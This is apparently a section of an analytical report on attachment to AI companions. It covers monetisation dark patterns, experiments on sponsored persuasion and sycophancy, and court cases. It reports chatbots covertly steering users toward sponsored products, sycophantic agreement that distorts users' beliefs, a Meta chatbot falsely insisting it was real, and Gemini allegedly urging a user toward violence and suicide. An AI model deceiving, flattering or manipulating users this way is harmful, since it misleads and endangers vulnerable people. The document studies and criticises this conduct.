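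Frenzen and Davis explain this by saying that the buyer gains from both the product and the friendship. A guest can therefore buy a plastic bowl without thinking it any better than the one in the supermarket, so the sale depends more on compliance than on persuasion. But the host and guests knew each other before the party, and close friends often share tastes, which could explain some of the purchases. A host also really benefits from the sale and will remember who bought nothing, while a chatbot user can only feel that the same is true of the chatbot.

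Youngme Moon tested whether a computer could create something similar. In *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000), people's willingness to tell a computer intimate things depended on the order of the exchange and on whether the computer first disclosed something about itself. A second experiment found that such exchanges can affect how consumers behave in later interactions. Moon summarises the result in those general terms, so it is evidence that swapping confidences with a machine has commercial consequences, but not that people spend more. Such exchanges also create rapport at most, rather than emotional attachment.

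### Where payment meets the bond

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertisements. According to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, many of them have sessions as long as those of gaming platforms but lose a large share of their users over time. Rauh and colleagues cite TechCrunch figures of 337 active companion apps in July 2025 and expected revenue of $120 million for the year, or about $360,000 per app. Losing users in such a crowded market gives a company a strong incentive to turn their affection into payments quickly.

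To see how the apps do this, Rauh and colleagues opened new accounts on Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025. They followed a script, bought the apps' virtual currency, subscribed and then cancelled. They recorded 276 dark patterns across the five apps, many of which involved money. Most would be familiar to anyone who has played a free mobile game, such as a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny "X".

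Other designs made the relationship itself part of the sale:

- **Memory.** Paradot told the user that it was creating memories of their conversations. When the user clicked to see them, it showed an offer to upgrade.
- **Affection scores.** Replika, Linky and Paradot track the relationship in levels, and reaching a new level unlocks features such as more "intimacy". All three also give the user virtual currency for opening the app each day.
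- **Gifts.** Users can buy things for the character, and Replika's avatar reacts happily when they do. The avatar also stands in the background of the subscription screen.
- **A better companion.** Paradot described the character as "smarter, more emotionally aware" after payment.

HiWaifu earns money from the bond more simply, by playing a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opens a chat. Someone who checks in on a character ten times a day sees ten advertisements, so attachment that brings users back more often would be profitable even if it made nobody more receptive to the products.

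The audit is good evidence about design, but it covers only a new user's first days and does not measure spending. The researchers sometimes disagreed about what counted as manipulation. In one disputed case, a character thanked the user for a purchase, as a shop assistant would.

### Complaints and the federal inquiry

Three advocacy groups made more serious accusations against Replika in January 2025, in a complaint to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) summarises the central allegation that the app's design leads users into emotional dependence and so causes them financial and other harm. According to Chow's *AI App Replika Accused of Deceptive Marketing* (2025), the groups allege that the chatbot sends a blurred "romantic" image that brings up an offer of the premium version when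 clicked, and that it suggests upgrading during emotionally or sexually charged parts of a conversation. Replika did not respond to Chow's requests for comment.

The allegation about timing matters most here, because an offer made just after a user's confession would use the bond in a way an ordinary paywall does not. The audit by Rauh and colleagues neither confirms nor refutes the allegation. They sent the characters only a few exploratory messages, so there were few emotionally charged moments when an offer could have appeared.

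Some complaints about companion products have little to do with attachment. In March 2026, the consumer group Truth in Advertising asked the FTC to investigate Shapes, a platform for chatbot companions. *Shapes, Inc* (2026) alleges that the platform misleadingly advertised its AI models as free and used a problematic "auto top-up" feature. Shapes did not reply to the group. If the allegations are true, this billing would be just as likely to affect users who felt nothing for the chatbot.

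In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain, among other things, how they make money from user engagement. The orders are part of a study without a specific law enforcement purpose (FTC, 2025), so receiving one does not imply that a company did anything wrong. None of the seven companies makes any of the five apps that Rauh and colleagues audited.

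The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* requires each company to report its monthly revenue from companion products by source and age group, and any link it has drawn between revenue and how much people use the product. Companies must also list the features that make chat sessions longer or more frequent, and describe what they tell users about recommendations paid for by third parties. The answers could show whether companies know that their heaviest users pay the most. They would be less useful for measuring attachment, because minutes of use are a poor proxy for it.

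The FTC does not seem to have published any findings as of early December 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that such studies often take years to produce a public report.

### What happens when a chatbot recommends a sponsored product

A company could also use a chatbot to sell other companies' products. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran the most informative experiment so far, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles and told them they would receive it. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and the others talked to a shopping assistant running on one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

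| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

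Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, though most of those who did could tell which books it favoured. The detection score is the share of the books people named as promoted that really were sponsored. Chance alone would give a score of 20%, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

Talking to a chatbot did little by itself to make people choose sponsored books. Nearly all of the effect came from instructing the chatbot to persuade, even though it had no relationship with the user to draw on. The chatbots praised the sponsored books, wrote about 67 more words on each than on the others, and added caveats to the others. Conversations with more of these caveats were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. Lavish praise made no measurable difference, perhaps because nearly every sponsored book received it. The models chose their own tactics,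 so these links may not be causal, but they suggest that what a chatbot leaves out can influence users as much as its charm does.

The stakes were low. Before they learned about the sponsorship, participants could swap their book for one dollar, and between 61% and 70% did, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. People kept sponsored choices about as often as freely made ones, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of real conviction. It seems at least as likely that most people didn't care much which book they got, which would have made them easy to steer. They would presumably be harder to steer when choosing something like a mortgage.

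Disclosure may reduce the influence of sponsored advice, but the evidence is inconclusive. Labels and a warning lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error was about seven points either way, so the true reduction could be as large as 12 points or zero. The labelled version also ran two weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited participants, so the comparison is slightly less reliable than if both had run at the same time.

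A clearer warning may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in Britain in July 2026 in which a chatbot was less persuasive when people were told that it was meant to persuade them. The experiment dealt with opinions on public issues, not products. Salvi and colleagues suspect that their participants saw which books had sponsors without realising that the chatbot's arguments were part of the promotion. If so, it would be more useful to disclose the chatbot's purpose. That may not help someone who believes that a companion chatbot cares about them, because they may take the warning to be about the company and keep trusting the character.

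Smaller or more technical studies also suggest that people often miss advertising and that models are willing to promote sponsors. *LLMAdBench* (2026) cites a study by Tang and colleagues in which 179 people often failed to recognise personalised advertisements inside a chatbot's answers, and sometimes preferred the answers that did not disclose them. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Wu and colleagues gave 23 models a gentle instruction to favour a sponsor, and most recommended a flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. That experiment tested models, so it doesn't show how many travellers would have paid the higher price. *Just Ask for a Table* also found that a short request for a comparison table almost eliminated sponsored recommendations in ten open models and eliminated them completely in two from OpenAI. Few people are likely to make that request during an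 intimate conversation with a companion, though.

None of these experiments used a companion or measured attachment. Salvi and colleagues' participants spent about 11 minutes on the whole study, and the researchers say it is an open question whether repeated contact would build trust or scepticism. There seems to be no published experiment in which a companion recommends a product to people who are attached to the companion.

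### Advertising in assistants and companions today

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by the end of August they were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is roughly a dollar a year for each weekly user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the advertising service covered 89 countries.

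Under its published rules, OpenAI labels advertisements in ChatGPT, says they do not influence the answers, and does not let advertisers see conversations. It does not show advertisements to users it believes to be under 18 or near discussions of health, mental health or politics. Its advertising policies also bar them from "certain conversations involving personal hardship, emotional vulnerability", which is the opposite of what the complaint accuses Replika of doing.

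If OpenAI keeps to these rules, its advertisements resemble the second row of the table much more than the third, and the chatbot in the second row sold hardly more sponsored books than a search page. Real advertisements should do somewhat better than randomly chosen books, because OpenAI matches them to the user. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that works out what the user wants over several turns of the conversation. According to OpenAI's guidance for advertisers, the system also uses some signals from the person's wider use of ChatGPT when personalisation is switched on. A user's disclosures could therefore help to sell things that the assistant itself never recommends.

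Advertisements and ChatGPT's answers are not completely separate, because users can ask ChatGPT about an advertisement they have seen. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT can refer back to such a conversation in later chats if the user lets it use chat history. In these conversations, the assistant discusses a sponsor's product in its own voice, and the user has to rely on OpenAI's promise that payment does not affect what it says.

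Google extended advertising to the desktop version of AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, in May 2025, according to *Just Ask for a Table*. Anthropic, by contrast, has said it does not plan to put advertisements in Claude, partly because people discuss sensitive matters with it, according to Stands' *OpenAI Introduces Ads in ChatGPT*. Rauh and colleagues describe companion apps that showed advertisements between or around conversations, but they do not report a character recommending another company's product for money.

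### Spending on a companion and spending on its advice

Attached users probably spend more on their companions, much as devoted football fans buy season tickets, but they may simply be paying for something they enjoy. Attachment becomes leverage if it gets them to pay for things they would turn down on reflection, or to buy a product because the companion recommended it. The home-party study makes this plausible, and the audit shows that companies have invoked the relationship when asking users to pay, but neither shows that attachment has this effect.

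Revenue figures would not show whether attachment causes spending either. Even if the most attached users spent the most, the spending might have come first, since people who have paid for a character's clothes, memories and voice have more to lose by leaving. Romance fraud victims gave similar reasons for sending one more payment.

For now, the rest of the argument is an inference from business incentives. Chen and Hiniker write that the behaviours they documented offer "possibilities for manipulative monetization", which is a fair description of the evidence. Companies also have incentives for restraint. Clumsy pressure makes people say they would quit an app, and in the eBook experiment, after learning that the chatbot had been promoting some of the titles, about 5% of participants gave up a book they had first kept.

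An app company could quite easily test whether emotional attachment leads users to buy things they later regret. It would show an upgrade offer to both new and attached users, at random either just after an emotional exchange or at a neutral moment, and then count how many bought it and how many cancelled within a month. If emotional timing raised both purchases and cancellations, mainly among attached users, that would show that it does. Companies routinely test the wording and timing of offers, so some may already have results like these. The FTC's order covers any research in which the seven companies linked revenue to engagement, but the makers of Replika and most other dedicated companion apps did not receive one.

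## Advice about partners, family and friends

The commercial motives behind sponsored advice mostly don't apply to advice about partners, family and friends, because a company has little to gain from a user's quarrel with a sister. But users often ask for this advice, and a chatbot can do harm just by agreeing with them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time, which gave them access to data that outside researchers rarely get.

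### Signs of distortion in real conversations

The researchers looked for three ways in which a conversation could lead users away from the truth or from their own values.

| What the conversation could distort | Example | Conversations with signs that it did |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The model confirms a user's suspicion that relatives are conspiring against them | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The model declares a partner "toxic" and tells the user to leave | None found |
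| Actions | The model writes message after message to a love interest, and the user sends them unchanged | 0.018% |

To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, because "mild" and "moderate" are only one level apart.

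Most of the ratings measure risk rather than harm, because a transcript can show that a user handed a decision to Claude but rarely whether the decision went against the user's values. Severe risk was uncommon. The most frequent kind, risk to users' beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would still be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least one kind of moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. Relationships were also the most common subject when users let Claude decide what they would do, and other people's thoughts and feelings were the most common subject of distorted beliefs. Claude sometimes gave confident verdicts about how a user's spouse felt, though it had heard only one side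 of the marriage and could not know.

In the clearest cases of harm, users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and then regretted it. Some wrote "It wasn't me," and others said they should have listened to their own intuition. The true rate is probably higher than 0.018%, because the researchers could count only people who came back to the same conversation and said what had happened.

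### Attachment and advice that took hold

Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors", conditions that might make harm more likely without being harmful in themselves. These were attachment, reliance on the AI, vulnerability (such as a mental health crisis) and authority projection, which means placing the AI's judgement above one's own. Some users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, though users more often treated it as an expert or mentor.

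Among conversations with at least a moderate risk, signs that the distortion had occurred were more common when any of the four factors was stronger. Attachment and authority projection had the largest associations with these signs. This is the closest thing to evidence from everyday use that a bond makes people easier to influence.

This correlation could have several other causes, though. Attached users, who treat Claude as a confidant, may be more likely to tell it how a message was received than users who treat it as a tool. They may also have longer conversations, which give a distortion more time to develop and provide more text in which to detect it. One summary of severe attachment describes conversations of 15 to more than 200 exchanges.

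A third factor could also cause both. For example, a person who is alone and in crisis may become attached to a chatbot and also act rashly on anyone's advice. Or the influence may come first, since a user could easily become devoted to a model that confirms their belief in a special destiny. The same model also rated attachment and distortion from the same transcript, so a line such as "you know better than me" could have raised both ratings.

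Researchers could address some of these problems by comparing conversations of equal length, or by following the same users as their attachment grew. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so they could not follow users over time.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users had acted on distorted advice or adopted a distorted value judgement, probably because many of them had come to regret it. But ratings were above average when users had adopted a distorted belief, which is consistent with most of them still holding it.

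### What agreement does to a quarrel

Experiments can show whether a chatbot's agreement changes how people handle a conflict. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models approve of what users do. It used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

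The paper's headline figure is that AI approves of users' actions 49% more often than people do, which seems to mean 49 percentage points. On general requests for advice, the models' approval rate was apparently 48 points above the human rate of 39%. On the Reddit posts, the human rate was zero by design, so a ratio can't be calculated.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. For half of them, the chatbot took their side. On seven-point scales, these people felt more in the right than the other half by about 1 point and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by about 0.5 points. Judging by the margins of error, these effects are roughly 0.6 and 0.25 standard deviations (SD). People also trusted the agreeable chatbot more and were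 more inclined to use it again.

The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, about 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

The comparison may overstate the effect of agreement. According to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people back down rather than agreement emboldening them. The researchers left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. That was reasonable, but it means the experiments can't show how much an agreeable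 chatbot changes what someone would have done without advice.

The chatbot's agreement influenced participants without an emotional bond, since they had never used the chatbot before. In one experiment, the researchers rewrote the same replies in the style of a close friend, and this had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Telling people that a human had written the reply made them trust it more but did not change the effect of agreement.

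Agreement had more effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. This complicates the argument that attachment increases a chatbot's influence, because users who think of a chatbot as a loyal friend might discount its support, as they would a best friend's. Users who think of it as both devoted and neutral would be the most easily influenced, and many participants did describe the agreeable chatbot as "fair" or "honest".

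### Training a model to be warm

If warmth itself makes models more agreeable, a company that builds a lovable companion will build one that flatters users, even if it doesn't mean to. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this on five models, including GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their content, then trained each model further on the rewritten replies.

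The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. On average, their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11 points when the user also stated a false belief, and to about 12 when the user said they were sad.

Ibrahim and colleagues also added messages in which the user expressed closeness to the model, and the gap did not change significantly. It narrowed to about 5 points when the user expressed admiration or deference. So declaring affection for a warm model, or treating it as an authority, doesn't seem to make its answers worse, at least in a single exchange about facts. If attachment explains the pattern in the Claude conversations, it more likely does so by affecting how users respond to the advice than by changing the advice itself.

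A later paper, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026), disputes the cause of the errors. The researchers trained three small models on a similar collection of conversations, once with warm replies and once with the original ones. Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. They conclude that the models got worse mainly because casual conversations differ so much from test questions.

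That objection is convincing for small models but less so for large ones. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of their larger models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these did about as well as the originals or better. The newer paper also can't settle the question of sycophancy, because its small models agreed with the user in more than 93% of test cases before any training, which left almost no room for an increase. With training material closer to the tests, most of the damage disappeared, but the warm models still scored lower on a test of honesty under pressure than models trained to vary their tone.

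*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 open models of up to 20 billion parameters and found that playing an agreeable character made some of them more sycophantic and others less, and had no effect on the rest.

No one seems to have repeated the warmth training on the leading models of late 2026, but *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models for sycophancy. In each conversation, a simulated user put pressure on the model over five messages. The models gave in or flattered the user in 26% to 64% of conversations, with GPT-6 Astra at 27% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 64%. Failures were most common in conversations about family and friends. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and favoured those in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight, had already failed.

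The researchers found that 94% of the failures came after the first reply, which they take as a sign that sycophancy builds up. But four of the five replies come after the first, so about 80% of failures would fall there even if they were evenly spread.

Pulipaka and colleagues then told GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first. Its sycophancy fell from 27% to 3%, but it ignored or misrepresented the user's feelings in 15.5% of the relevant tests, up from about 1%. Instructions that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth cut sycophancy to 8% without making the model colder. The researchers tuned those instructions to their own test, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that companies can make chatbots less sycophantic while keeping them warm.

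### From a complaint to a sent message

An invented example illustrates how these findings could fit together. A woman is angry because her husband has cancelled a visit to her parents for the second time.

She first has to choose whom to tell. She could ring her sister, who knows the husband and might point out that he has worked three weekends in a row. Instead, she opens an app she has talked to every night for a year. Attachment can already matter here, through greater exposure, because it leads her to take the question to the chatbot.

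A woman who has confided in a chatbot for a year might tell it about a quarrel with her husband, and it might reply that her anger makes sense and that he keeps putting her last. It can say "keeps" because it has stored her earlier complaints. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a finding by Jain and colleagues that models agree with users more when they have earlier conversation or a stored profile to draw on. A long relationship supplies both, so the replies could become more one-sided over the year even if the woman felt nothing for the chatbot.

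Next, she decides whether to believe the chatbot. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that she will feel more justified and less willing to make peace than if it had criticised her. If she is attached to it, she may trust it more and look for fewer objections, or she may trust it less because she remembers that it always takes her side. Attachment could make her more susceptible at this stage, but no experiment has tested whether it does.

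She then asks the chatbot for help with a message. It writes that she is "done being an afterthought" and needs some space. She would not normally talk like that, but the message sounds firm and clear, so she sends it. Someone less attached might have rewritten it. Some users have described companions that act jealous of partners, and a companion like that might have written something harsher.

Her husband is hurt and replies angrily. She tells the chatbot, which comforts her and stores the reply as one more example of his behaviour. The next quarrel starts with a longer list of grievances.

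A person with no attachment to a chatbot could go through all of these steps, and not all of the users who regretted their messages to partners were in love with Claude. Comparing people's own companions with unfamiliar chatbots, as outlined earlier, would show what attachment adds here too. Studies of quarrels should also include a neutral reply and measure whether people send the message, as well as how they feel about it.

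Agreement may also be the right response. If the husband had been controlling her money and reading her messages, a chatbot that urged her to see his side could harm her. We can't tell from these studies how often users who got support against a partner needed it.

### Human contact and overall effects

Chatbots also encourage people to turn to others. One of the companions in Chen and Hiniker's interviews urged an anxious student to go out and talk to people. In the Claude conversations, some of the most dependent users avoided other sources of support even though Claude had recommended them. Claude's recommendations count against the idea that it was trying to isolate these users, but their avoidance shows that good advice may not be enough, even from a chatbot that someone depends on.

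The best direct test of harm to relationships found no overall harm. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The two groups did not differ significantly in social health, which includes feeling part of a community, or in their relationships with other people.

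The result makes it unlikely that three weeks with a companion badly damages the average person's social life. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 or 0.3 SD. The participants also used Replika because the researchers paid them to, and they used it for ten minutes a day, which leaves plenty of time for friends. An average across 183 volunteers can't rule out rare and severe harm, such as the deaths at issue in lawsuits against chatbot companies.

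People who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to have a stronger wish for company, and they reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. Guingrich and Graziano call this a possible cause for concern, but their measure counted helpful and harmful effects alike. Someone who felt Replika had made them a better listener could score as high as someone who felt it had driven their friends away.

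## Court cases and investigated incidents

Most of what we know about the rare, severe harms that small trials miss comes from courts and reporters. In four of the best-documented cases, someone who had grown close to a chatbot acted, or allegedly acted, on what it told them. The evidence varies widely in quality. In one case an English judge heard six days of psychiatric testimony, and in another a reporter obtained the full transcript of the conversation. The other two led to American lawsuits that have not produced a verdict, which means much of the public information about them comes from one side.

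### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen and later pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) describes his messages to Sarai, an AI companion he had created on Replika.

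Chail joined Replika on 2 December, 23 days before his arrest. He had formed his plan early in 2021, applied for police and army jobs to get closer to the royal family, and bought the crossbow in November. His Replika chatbot, Sarai, so cannot have given him the idea, but it may have encouraged him. It said it didn't think he was mad or delusional when he asked, and it reassured him when he asked whether he could go after his target sooner than planned. On Christmas Eve it said it would never let him die, but agreed that they would be united in death. He later told a psychiatrist that being united with Sarai in death had been quite a big motive.

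On 11 December, Sarai also wrote that Chail's purpose was to live. Chail told the police that he remembered this while hiding in the grounds and gave himself up because of it. Hilliard accepted this explanation, although Chail had an obvious reason to prefer it to saying he had lost his nerve.

The psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic, but two who took opposite sides both thought the chatbot might have influenced him. Dr Brown, who was treating him, thought his loneliness and depression made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, believed Chail knew he was talking to software but thought its support might have strengthened his intentions.

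Hilliard found that Chail was psychotic by the day of the offence and believed he was talking to an angel through the app. Chail had experienced a female figure since childhood and identified Sarai with her, so part of his attachment predated Replika. Hilliard did not decide whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot, because the sentence depended on Chail's own responsibility. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody and a further five on licence. Chail was to stay in Broadmoor, a secure hospital, until he had received the treatment he needed. Replika's maker was not a party to the case, and the remarks include no response from it.

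### Thongbue Wongbandue and "Big sis Billie"

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, had suffered a stroke and recently become confused. In March 2025 he packed a suitcase to visit "Big sis Billie" in New York, a chatbot Meta had created for Facebook Messenger that he took for a real woman. He fell on his way to the train and died three days later.

*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes the chat transcript, which the family gave to Reuters. Wongbandue first addressed the chatbot, Billie, as a sister. He told Billie that he had had a stroke, that he was confused, and that he liked Billie. Billie said it had feelings for him beyond a sister's, and he suggested they wait and meet first. It then offered to visit him, and he said he could go to New York instead. He asked repeatedly whether it was real. It answered "I'm REAL"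 and gave him an address.

A notice that AI generated the messages appeared at the top of the conversation, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. "AI" also appeared in small type under Billie's name, beside a blue tick that Meta uses to mark authentic profiles. The user's wife and daughter spent the day trying to keep him at home, and his son called the police. They did not know that his friend Billie was a chatbot, so they could not tell him, though knowing this might have stopped him.

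This case is unusually clear evidence that a chatbot's messages led to an action, because Wongbandue had no reason to make the journey without the invitation. It is weaker evidence about attachment, since the whole exchange was about a thousand words long and he seems to have believed he was going to meet a person. In that respect he was more like a victim of romance fraud than a typical Replika user.

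Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it let chatbots claim to be real people. Its internal rules, which Horwitz saw and Meta confirmed as authentic, did not restrict such claims or invitations to meet. Four months after the death, Billie was still suggesting dates to a Reuters reporter, so its messages to Wongbandue were not an isolated malfunction. Horwitz reports no lawsuit.

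### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot that imitated Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies and Google in October 2024. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reports that Garcia alleged Character Technologies programmed its chatbots to pass as "a real person, a licensed psychotherapist, and an adult lover", and that her son no longer wanted to live outside the world they offered. She also alleged that he told the character he would "come home right now" moments before he died.

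That message suggests a strong bond, but it is weaker evidence of influence because it doesn't show whether the chatbot's replies had changed what he was going to do. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) notes that he had also been struggling with his mental health.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including wrongful death, but dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The companies had argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, and Conway replied that they had not explained why a language model's output counts as speech. At this stage, an American court assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy, so Conway did not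 decide whether the chatbot caused the death.

The parties to Garcia's suit agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the dispute. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed in principle to settle several similar suits. Character.AI had declined to discuss Garcia's suit with Reuters, but said it told users prominently that its characters were not real people and had added safeguards for children.

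### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old in Florida, began using Gemini, Google's general-purpose assistant, in August 2025 for everyday matters such as shopping and travel. He died by suicide on 2 October. His father, Joel, found chat logs that filled 2,000 printed pages and sued Google in March 2026. Wall Street Journal reporters read transcripts of the chats, so the public evidence goes beyond the complaint. To Vima republished their report.

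Gavalas talked to Gemini about his estranged wife, switched to its voice mode and told it "You're way too real." He named it Xia, and it called him its husband and "my king". The Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* reports that he paid $250 a month for the premium version, and NDTV reports that he and the chatbot exchanged more than 1,000 messages in one day.

Gemini told Gavalas that it needed a robotic body for them to be together. According to his father, it sent him to a storage facility near Miami airport to intercept a truck carrying one. O'Brien (2026) reports the allegation that he was to stage a "catastrophic accident" there and destroy all records and witnesses. Gavalas told the chatbot that he had gone there armed, but no truck came. A second trip also failed. Gemini then said that they could be together only if he gave up his physical life. He replied that he was terrified and worried about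 his family, but it kept encouraging him.

If this account is accurate, emotional attachment influenced the user more in this case than in any of the others. Each request made sense only as something a husband might do for his wife, and a person who felt nothing for Gemini would have had no reason to drive to the airport. But Gavalas also had to believe that Xia was real, and the record is not enough to separate the effect of his love from the effect of that belief.

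Google describes the conversations as a long fantasy role play and says that Gemini made clear it was an AI and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. The transcripts partly support this. Gemini reminded him on several occasions that it was a language model, and sometimes tried to end the conversation. NDTV counts at least 12 attempts to intervene and reports that Gavalas repeatedly steered the chat back into the story. But his father alleges that Gemini adopted its romantic persona without being asked, and that it said no when Gavalas asked whether this was role play. The transcripts run to 2,000 pages, so both accounts could be accurate for different days.

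The two sides also describe his earlier state differently. His father says he had no known mental health problems. The Miami Herald found that before the chats began he was going through a divorce, faced a domestic violence charge and had stopped paying his mortgage. The family's lawyer told TIME that the divorce was one reason the conversations became more intimate.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026, arguing that a chatbot's changing output is not suited to product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). In July it added that nobody can sue over a hazard that lies in words and ideas, as MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026) reports. A court could accept these arguments without deciding whether Gemini influenced Gavalas.

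### A feedback loop between user and chatbot

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a vulnerable person and an agreeable chatbot can fall into a similar pattern.

The loop begins when a user voices a suspicion or a hope. Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so the chatbot tends to confirm what the user writes. The user then grows more certain and writes with more conviction, which leads to stronger confirmation because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. The relationship can escalate in the same way, since a user who addresses the chatbot as a partner gets replies written as a partner would write them. The user may also see less of other people, who might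 have objected. In this account, attachment both results from the loop and helps drive it.

Dohnány and colleagues tested part of the idea in 300 simulated conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personas, which ranged from feeding paranoia to asking open questions. Paranoia in either one increased paranoia in the other. The simulation makes it plausible that a chatbot would become more paranoid in response to a paranoid user, but the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce the paranoia, and no human took part. They acknowledge that the simulation reveals little about how people think.

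The Gavalas case fits the loop best, because the story repeatedly resumed and grew more elaborate after reminders that Xia was fictional. Chail's case fits only partly. He wrote in his journal that he had lied to almost everyone except the chatbot, Sarai, which left it as the only one in a position to object. Sarai reassured him about his sanity and his timing, which fits the loop, but it objected when he said he would probably die, and he eventually acted on that objection. Wongbandue's exchange was too short for much amplification, and the chatbot, Billie, was the one that introduced the romance.

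A chatbot may also introduce the belief itself. Micky Small was using ChatGPT to work on screenplays when, by her account, it told her in spring 2025 that it had been with her "through lifetimes". According to OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026), she thought this was crazy, but the chatbot insisted and its claims began to seem compelling. She spent two months caught up in them and was still recovering in February 2026. Repetition did not seem to help in the stealth trial on basic income, but the assistant in that trial made brief remarks about a policy and did not tell users who they were.

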